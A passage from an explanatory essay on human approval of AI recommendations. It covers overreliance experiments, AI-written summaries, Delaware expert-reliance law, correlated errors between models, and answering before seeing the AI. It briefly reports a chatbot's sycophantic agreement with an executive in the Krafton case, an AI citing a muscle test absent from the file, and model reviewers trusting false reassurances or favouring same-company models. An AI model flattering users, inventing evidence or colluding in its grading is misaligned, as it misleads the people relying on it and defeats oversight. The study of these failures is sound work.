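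Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the AI explanations caught about half as many errors as people who read the retrieved paragraphs. Irons and colleagues also tested performance on the wrong answers alone and found that the AI-explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

Even the 40% may overstate how well the participants did. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, but some of its explanations for wrong answers gave reasons the answer was incorrect, and the researchers left those in. Someone who believed every explanation would have caught those errors and rejected almost nothing else, which is close to what this group did.

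The participants had also read that "a different AI" would check each answer, although the same model had written the answers and the explanations. They were members of the public with little at stake, so professional data curators might be more sceptical. The full article helped most with answers that drew on several passages, where readers of AI explanations were significantly less accurate. For short factual answers, the material made no significant difference to accuracy.

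### When an explanation makes checking easier

Regulators had hoped that explanations would help professionals notice when an AI system was wrong. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the results. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 with a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

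The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. The heatmaps did little to restore it, even though they highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant and then diagnose the patient herself.

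In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and checking most explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task itself. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

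The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because following a line until it hits a wall is much easier than solving the maze. When the researchers gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions as much as those who had no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit.

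A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* is what accepting a wrong one would cost the approver, and *k* is the effort of a check that would find the error. In a large maze, the highlighted line greatly reduces *k*. The heatmap on an X-ray hardly changes it, because knowing where the model looked doesn't tell a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia.

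Under the inequality, if a better system cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, checking has to become ten times easier to remain equally worthwhile, so approvers may no longer have enough reason to open a document they once did. *L* also depends on what the approver stands to lose. A reviewer who suffers nothing when a claimant wrongly loses money has a low *L*, even if the claimant's loss is large.

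Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correctly solved maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. But in Johnson's experiment with the invented bone disease, participants with more at stake accepted more wrong diagnoses. One possible reason is that people can check a maze solution against the walls, while extra effort on an ambiguous image may only produce more doubt.

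The mazes also suited explanations unusually well, because the highlighted route always exposed the AI's mistake. A language model, however, can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI system to assess skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the system more, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, though still present, among people with clinical training.

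Approvers with technical expertise can also be misled. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. People who already agree with a recommendation may barely read the explanation, as the hidden instruction in Spillner and colleagues' experiment suggested.

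The recent experiments mostly support the idea that ease of checking is what matters. In Irons's experiment, retrieved paragraphs saved time, and people who read them still caught most of the errors because they could compare the answer with the source's words. The explanations in Warren's experiment quoted the evidence and did not increase over-reliance. But the AI explanations in Irons's experiment were the quickest material to use and the worst for catching errors. An explanation can make it easier to decide without making it easier to tell whether the AI is wrong.

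### Contrary evidence on the screen

Sometimes the approver sees the decisive evidence and still doesn't use it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

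| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
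| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels made them look accurate. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, against 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" group got an effective drug. A physician who compared those totals would conclude that the AI was right. To check the labels, she had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were the same for both labels.

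The second experiment did not have this problem, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physician did. The average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. The ratings for the two labels still differed by 20 points, and both were far above zero.

The ratings may have been high partly because some physicians misunderstood "effectiveness". A physician who took it to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would have answered about 70 in both experiments. This misunderstanding can't explain why the ratings differed between the labels.

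Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other patient information, and work in a profession that trains them to follow tested classifications. This is a better defence of the early treatment decisions than of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The task was much simpler than real clinical work, so the effect may differ in size there.

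The result still undermines the materials test. Each outcome appeared on screen right after the decision, so a log would show that every physician had received all the evidence needed to reject the labels. But to use that evidence, physicians had to keep a mental tally of recoveries by label and treatment. A running table of recovery rates would have made the comparison much easier, though Vinas and colleagues did not test one.

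### When the AI writes the briefing

An approver may see only the AI's summary of a record, not the record itself. If two patients' records produce the same summary, but one patient has an allergy that the summary left out, an approver who reads only the summary can't learn of the allergy, however carefully they read, and has to treat both patients alike.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries of patient records. The comments were mostly positive. When a summary was inaccurate, the physicians complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented facts. However, one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate." If the system that makes the recommendation makes the same mistake, it may recommend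 an operation, and the summary will appear to support it.

Someone with the full record can check an invented fact against it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient's record stated that the dose of a diabetes drug had gone up because the disease was getting worse. A clinician who checked found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has no statement to check. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs without explaining them. The clinician noticed the gap because the combination of painkillers was unusual, and might have missed it if the prescription had been more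 ordinary.

People also leave things out of summaries. In the simulated records, clinicians gave the AI's summary a higher average rating than the human one in 25 of 70 cases, and one of those human summaries contained a significant omission. An AI briefing poses a particular danger because the same system may have written the recommendation. The approver may then take the agreement between the two documents as confirmation, although both could repeat a single misreading.

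A board that hears only from the person proposing a deal is in a similar position, though Trans Union's directors could have questioned Van Gorkom. An approver with an AI briefing may have a better safeguard, a link to the original record, but it helps only if she opens it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, recommends that hospitals keep the original record accessible and that summaries identify their source documents and dates, which would make checking much quicker.

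Guidance on AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, often relies on the doctor to verify the draft. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, one guidance document requires her to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete." She has some chance of doing so because she was there and may remember what the patient told her. A claims reviewer who reads a summary of someone else's notes has no memory of the consultation, so she needs the notes to judge whether the summary is complete.

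An AI system can also support its advice with evidence that does not exist. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians written cases and planted errors in some of the AI's suggestions. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the physicians' file. The file mentioned drooping eyelids and antibodies that pointed to a different illness. Physicians with access to flawed suggestions in half their cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose suggestions were all accurate. Checking the file for the test would have been quick, but only someone who had the file and thought to look could have done it.

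An organisation might ask a second AI system to check the first one's briefing, but the second system may accept false reassurances. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models looked for security flaws in code using notes from another program. False notes that a safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about missing checks never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Verifying each note separately recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment didn't involve human approvers, but it suggests that an AI reviewer should verify reassuring statements such as "no known allergies" as carefully as warnings.

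### Which materials test is worth using

The materials an organisation supplied limit which errors its approvers could have caught, but don't show whether they tried to catch them. Knowing which materials an approver opened is more informative, mainly when she didn't open the decisive record. Counting documents adds little, because a summary, an explanation and a confidence score from one system may contain less independent information than a single page of a patient's notes.

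The most predictive version of the test is narrower. The approver passes if they opened something that the AI did not write and that would have looked different if the recommendation had been wrong. In Irons's experiment, people who had such material caught about twice as many errors as people who had only the AI's explanation. This is better evidence about what a group of approvers is likely to catch than about whether one of them exercised judgment in a given case. The physicians in Vinas's experiments would have passed this test easily.

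An insurer could audit denials that later proved wrong. For each one, an auditor would find the fact that contradicted the recommendation and check whether the reviewer had access to it. If the fact appeared only in notes that the software never displayed, the insurer needs to change the file. If the log shows that the fact was on a page the reviewer never opened, her approval could not have depended on it. If she opened the page and approved the denial anyway, she may have missed the fact, misunderstood it or deferred to the system, and the auditor can't tell which from the log.

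## Relying on the AI as an adviser

Directors who cannot check a document can ask someone who knows the subject, and Delaware law protects them if they follow the advice. Many people who approve AI recommendations think they are in the same position, because the system has processed more cases than they have. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the law requires of an adviser and whose mistakes the approver is supposed to catch.

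### What the statute protects

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers advice from "any other person," such as an outside lawyer or an investment bank, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

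The Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early ruling in the Disney litigation, explains how shareholders can attack such reliance. They alleged that Disney's board had relied on Graef Crystal, a pay consultant, and that neither he nor the directors had calculated what Ovitz would receive if Disney dismissed him without cause. Crystal later said he wished somebody had. The court held that his hindsight did not count against the directors, because it presumes that a board relied on its expert properly. To rebut that presumption, shareholders must allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

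1. the directors did not actually rely on the expert;
2. they did not rely in good faith;
3. they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
4. the company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame for that;
5. they failed to consider something material and available that was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised; or
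6. the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The complaint alleged nothing of the kind, so the court upheld its dismissal. Only the fifth ground concerns whether the directors should have noticed the mistake themselves, and it covers only glaring mistakes.

### Informed without being independent

The law lets directors defer to experts because directors often have no better option. Uebler (2010) writes that boards often have to rely on experts, particularly to value a company, and H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* adds that nobody can expect directors to verify every detail. If a bank values companies better than the directors do, overruling it would make their decisions worse.

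A board can therefore be informed in the legal sense without forming a view of its own, and it can still stop bad deals. Suppose a bank objects to 70% of the bad deals that managers propose, and the board always follows the bank. The board then rejects 70% of the bad deals, even though no director has examined the figures. The board is an effective check on the managers, but it is no check on the bank because it always follows the bank's advice.

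Someone approving an AI recommendation usually has no independent adviser like the bank. The system both proposes the decision and advises on it, so an approver who always defers catches none of its mistakes. She is like a Trans Union director whose only adviser on the $55 offer was Van Gorkom. Section 141(e) fits better when the AI reviews somebody else's proposal, such as when a doctor prescribes a drug and software checks the dose. A pharmacist who always defers to that software will still stop some of the doctor's mistakes.

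### Whether software can be an expert

Most recent legal writing places AI outside section 141(e) as it stands. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, points out that every case applying the provision so far has involved information that people produced, and that an AI system is not an officer, an employee, a committee or an expert "person." Section 141 requires each director to be a "natural person," but an adviser need only be a "person," so an investment bank qualifies. Software is not a legal person of either kind.

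Mojica wants Delaware's legislature to reform the law. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks existing duties can adapt. Applying the three elements by analogy, Petrin says directors should use AI output in good faith, make sure the query is within the tool's competence, and select the tool with reasonable care. A law firm's article on Mondaq argues that directors must rely on AI through the people who use and validate it, because those people remain accountable for what they present to the board.

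That approach moves the problem to the employee who wrote the report. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed this problem in a 2026 lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*. Australian law protects directors who delegate a task to someone they reasonably believe to be "reliable and competent." Bell asked whether a delegate who uses AI must be competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He suggested that boards require managers to disclose whether they used AI in a report, how they obtained and verified the information, and whether they consider it reliable.

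Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that reliance on an AI system must be "systematic, informed, and periodically reassessed" when the system monitors a company's critical risks. He says directors need to know what part the system plays, whether anyone has validated it, and how they will learn of problems, but not how the model works internally. Matera is writing about the duty of oversight, which directors breach only through bad faith, so a board could fall well short of this advice without being liable. The law firm Goodwin (2026) similarly says that, under the duty of care, directors who use AI to inform themselves need a reasonable understanding of the tool and cannot substitute untested output for their own judgment.

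Australia also sets a stricter test for relying on advice. Section 189 of its Corporations Act protects a director only if she makes an "independent assessment" of the information. According to Better Boards, Bell concluded that the section does not cover raw AI output because no person prepared it. The law firm Lander & Rogers says an independent assessment may be extremely difficult, if not impossible, when nobody can explain the system's reasoning.

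The difficulty is real for a one-off decision but smaller for repeated ones. A director cannot observe a banker's reasoning either, but she can compare the banker's earlier advice with what later happened. An organisation can do that far more easily with a system that has made 100,000 recommendations than with a bank that has valued a few companies. Mojica objects that AI has no professional credentials, cannot give sworn assurances and cannot be punished for misconduct. These objections are mainly about accountability, which matters because an expert who fears a lawsuit has a reason to mention doubts, but they are little help in judging how often the advice is right.

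Some scholars worry about too little reliance on AI. Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that courts may come to regard directors who decide without AI as uninformed. They concede that the few available studies show people struggling to combine AI advice with their own reasoning and tending to rely on it fully, especially on questions with many numbers. If both claims are right, the law could push directors to use AI that they then follow without question. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that courts should defer to a board only where AI supports human judgment without replacing it.

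Judges have said little about this. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that by May 2026 no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. In the most relevant ruling, *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), Australia's Federal Court accepted that AI can help directors get through their papers but warned against AI summaries as a substitute for careful reading, as Petrin reports.

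### The elements as questions about a system

Section 141(e) protects directors, not claims reviewers or radiologists, but its elements are useful to anyone auditing a sign-off because each can be rephrased as an answerable question about the AI system.

| Element | Question | Answer that would undermine reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | How often is the system wrong on this kind of case? | Nobody knows, or the tests used other kinds of case |
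| Reasonable care in selection | Who chose the system, and who tested it? | Only the vendor tested it |
| Good faith | What would have warned the approver about this output? | She saw a warning and ignored it |
| Periodic reassessment | When did anyone last measure the error rate? | Before the latest update to the system |

A person relying on the AI needs to know how competent it is on the particular kind of case being decided. Suppose a vendor tested its system on 5,000 insurance claims, of which 20 concerned rare diseases, and the system made no mistakes on those 20. Even a system that gets 14% of rare-disease claims wrong would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1%, the vendor would need about 300 rare-disease claims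 without a mistake.

Approvers seldom choose the system they use, so selecting it is mainly a question for their employer. A board can get expert help with that choice. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Oversight of AI* (2026) notes that directors often rely on management and outside experts under section 141(e), and a human expert who has tested an AI system fits the statute much better than the system does.

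The warning signs Matera lists include deteriorating performance, falling alert rates, and conflicts between a system's output and outside evidence such as a regulator's inquiry. If a fraud detector flags fewer payments each month, there may be less fraud, or the detector may be missing more of it, so a falling alert rate is easy to mistake for good news.

An organisation with good answers to all four questions has sound reasons to use the system. But the answers are the same for every approver, so they don't show whether a particular approver would reject a wrong recommendation or approve anything.

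### What people do with an accuracy figure

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that how often lay participants changed their own predictions to match a model's depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed. Telling approvers how accurate a system is may therefore lead them to follow a good model more often without helping them notice when it is wrong.

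A single accuracy figure can hardly help an approver tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because it is the same for every case. In one experiment, Schlicker and colleagues gave physicians an accuracy figure of 96%, which doesn't show which 4% of recommendations to reject. In signal detection theory, such a figure can shift the approver's criterion, or how readily she accepts recommendations, but it doesn't improve her ability to discriminate between them.

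In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. This helped them match their trust to the model's reliability, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. Learning that the AI is unsure does little to help someone who is equally unsure.

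A professional who can find the errors might gain more. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

- 900 routine cases, with 18 errors (2%);
- 100 unusual cases, with 32 errors (32%).

An approver who knows only that the system is 95% accurate has no reason to treat the two groups differently. Suppose she has time to check 100 files properly and finds 90% of the errors in them. If she picks the files at random, she will catch four or five of the 50 errors. If she knows both error rates and checks the unusual cases, she will catch about 29. She catches more with the same skill and time because she knows where to look. She loses that gain if she disregards the higher error rate and approves the unusual cases anyway.

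### Advisers with an interest in the answer

Investment banks that advise on mergers often earn most of their fee only if the deal closes, and the same bank may write the fairness opinion. The evidence only partly supports critics' long-held suspicion that these opinions are rubber stamps. *Information Production by Investment Banks* (Matthew Cain and David Denis, 2013) found that contingent fees did not affect the accuracy of the valuations behind the opinions, though banks working for buyers valued the target more optimistically than banks working for sellers. *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song, 2009) found that buyers who obtained an opinion paid lower premiums on average, while opinions for sellers made no difference to the outcome.

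Studies of this kind miss most unfavourable opinions, because a board whose bank calls a price unfair will usually renegotiate or abandon the deal. The opinions that become public are almost all favourable, so, like the pharmacist's two hundred approvals, they don't show whether the advisers were careful.

An AI vendor earns a fee from its product, so it has an interest in the result when it tests that product itself. An organisation can deal with this by paying someone else to do the testing. Bias is a harder problem when a model assesses its own output or that of a closely related model, because it can arise without any incentive. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used leading models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same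 company. When both models had chosen the same wrong answer, the grader marked it as right.

The explanations in Irons's experiment had a similar weakness because the same model wrote both the answers and the arguments for them. A flat fee removes a bank's reason to favour a deal, but no change to a vendor's contract would stop a model from repeating its own mistake when it explains its answer.

Sometimes the bias comes from the person asking. Krafton, a games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Krafton's lawyers warned the chief executive that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not remove this obligation and would expose the company to legal risk. The chief executive then turned to an AI chatbot for help (*Chatbot Conversations Evidenced Pretextual Nature of Buyer's Conduct*, 2026). In March 2026 a Delaware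 court ruled that Krafton had breached the contract by dismissing three executives without cause and taking control of the studio (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, 2026).

Bell cited the case as an example of AI's "seductive self-confidence and sycophantic agreement." Clients have always been able to look for a more obliging lawyer, but asking a chatbot is quick and nearly free. An auditor who found the chatbot's advice in the file would need to know that the chief executive had consulted it only after his lawyers disagreed with him.

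### A second opinion from another model

A second AI system might be able to check the first when the first cannot check itself, but this works well only if the two make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones. On one set of four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

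*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions, where models that answered a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model (90.5%), although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

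Choosing dissimilar models reduces errors slightly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their responses to ordinary chat prompts and used the results to pick groups of five. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by equally capable groups.

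For an approver, the important number is how many of the first system's errors the second would expose by disagreeing. For yes-or-no decisions, where two wrong answers are always the same, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an idea of how large *r* can be. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts are not claims decisions, so the table borrows these values only for illustration. The first system again makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

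| Second reviewer | Error rate | Correlation | Wrong recommendations exposed (of 50) | Right ones disputed (of 950) | Errors left where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with unrelated errors | 5% | 0 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| Model with some shared errors | 5% | 0.2 | 38 | 38 | 1.3% |
| Model with mostly shared errors | 5% | 0.77 | 11 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Person | 15% | 0.2 | 27 | 127 | 2.7% |

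Before a second model checks them, 5% of the recommendations are wrong. If the second model agrees with a recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is wrong drops to 0.3% when the two models' errors are unrelated, but only to 4% when the second model shares most of the first one's errors. An approver who sees the two models agree will probably feel much more confident in either case.

### A second opinion from a person

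The person in the last row makes three times as many mistakes as either model, yet exposes more than twice as many errors as the model with a correlation of 0.77. A less accurate reviewer can be a better check if her mistakes are different from the AI's. But she also disputes 127 recommendations that were right, and somebody has to settle each dispute. If whoever settles them usually sides with the AI because it is more accurate overall, most of the benefit is lost.

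The low correlation also depends on the second person working independently. A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may repeat its mistakes, as the radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment, and another reviewer who has also seen it may add little. Even someone who hasn't seen it will tend to make the same errors if she works from the same incomplete information, as happened in the Madrid consultations. The physician and the assistant both lacked the answers to questions the physician hadn't asked, and a second physician reading the notes would have lacked them too.

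## Forming a view before seeing the recommendation

An approver can give an independent second opinion herself by deciding the case before she sees the AI's recommendation. In this workflow, called AI-second, she examines the file and records a view, then sees the recommendation and keeps or changes her answer. In the AI-first workflow, she sees the recommendation before recording a view.

### Why the order might matter

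People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A claims reviewer who opens a file and first sees an AI recommendation to deny the claim may look for reasons to deny it and stop once she finds one. If she has to decide before seeing the recommendation, she must search the evidence herself.

The AI-second workflow is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses are used to interrupt snap diagnoses.

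Corporate law has no equivalent test. Directors normally hear a proposal first, and Delaware judges don't ask what the directors would have concluded without it. Trans Union's directors learned of the $55 offer from Van Gorkom's presentation. If he had asked each of them beforehand to write down what the company was worth, they might have noticed that they did not know. Colorado came closer with a stricter draft that gave credit for a judgment recorded before the output was available, but the state adopted the looser version.

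An approver can also anchor on her own early answer. Having committed to it, she may stick to it even when the AI's recommendation is correct, so the AI-second workflow could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

### Early support

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting a statistical model's predictions. In online experiments, 1,156 people estimated the risk that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date, and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. Some saw the model's estimate from the start, while others gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the model's.

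Participants performed best in both settings when they estimated first, though Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, describe the gain as marginal. Participants did not adjust their reliance to how well the model was performing, however its recommendations were presented, so estimating first did not solve the problem of knowing when to trust the model.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied what people do with wrong advice. Their 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

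When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The forcing design raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%. People without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct with it, 56% without). Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, these averages imply that participants' accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. With forcing, participants caught more of the AI's errors but followed its good advice less often.

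Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and combined them in their main figures, so the 16-point drop in over-reliance doesn't measure the effect of answering first alone. Forcing also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only participants who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing on questions where the AI was wrong.

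### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Both of those experiments used members of the public. Fogliato and colleagues instead recruited 19 veterinary radiologists from the pet healthcare company Mars, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, while the other eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output.

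The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answers are most reliable.

| | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs rejected | 62% | 66% |
| Right AI outputs rejected | 4% | 6% |
| Difference | 58 points | 60 points |

The radiologists who answered first rejected slightly more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations. The gap between those two rejection rates, which measures whether a verdict depends on the merits, was nearly the same in both groups. The two-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance in a study this small.

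The AI-second readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. When their first answer conflicted with the AI, they switched about 5% of the time. The AI was more accurate than they were, at 94% against 90%, and they ended up disagreeing with it on 11% of findings. Together, these figures mean the AI was right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements, so the readers' first answers seem to have anchored them.

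Seeing the AI's output first had one benefit. When AI-first readers found a critical problem that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for AI-second readers. They seem to have treated the disagreement as a reason to check. The estimates are rough because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. When the AI did flag a critical finding, readers reported it about equally often in either order (67% and 65%).

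The puzzle experiments by Swaroop and colleagues were more encouraging, because participants under time pressure over-relied on the AI less when they answered before seeing its recommendation. So by 2024 it was reasonable to expect that answering first would reduce over-reliance somewhat, but would also lead people to ignore some good advice.

### Physicians and a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on a system that was breaking down. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The rest classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change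 their answer.

All the participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also mismatched the sound of the heartbeat and its picture on the screen, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy after seeing the recommendations fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The AI-second group did no better overall. In the last block it scored 52.1% and the AI-first group scored 64.6%, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

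Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these scores are also the share of errors that participants caught. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. The AI-second group's first answers had been more accurate than its final ones, and its unaided accuracy had not declined significantly over the experiment. These participants had listened to the evidence and often reached the right answer, but then switched to the AI's wrong one.

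Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap is roughly −2 to +27 points. That range includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that answering first makes physicians worse. But it does make a substantial benefit unlikely in the block where protection mattered most.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

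### Why they gave up correct answers

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the AI-second group, confidence in the first answer was measurably lower by the third block, but trust in the system was not measurably lower until the fourth. A physician who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system may decide that she is the one making mistakes. The researchers call this interpretation exploratory and did not test it separately.

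Deferring was a sensible policy at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

How often she and the system disagreed should have changed her mind. If the system had worked as advertised, its recommendation would have differed from her first answer in about 22% of cases. The next table shows what she would have seen instead, assuming her own accuracy stayed at 80%.

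| Block | AI accuracy | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 60% | 44% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% |

A sharp rise like this means that the physician, the system or the mix of cases has changed. Someone reviewing recordings one at a time may not keep count, but software can. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once. They could monitor a record of first answers even before anyone knows which diagnoses were right.

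The experiment differs from a clinic in that participants had no patient in front of them and little clinical information. Real systems also seldom fail so completely within 40 cases, and a more gradual failure might be even harder to notice. All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. In the last block, the mismatched picture could have confused people regardless of the AI's advice.

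### Results from other fields

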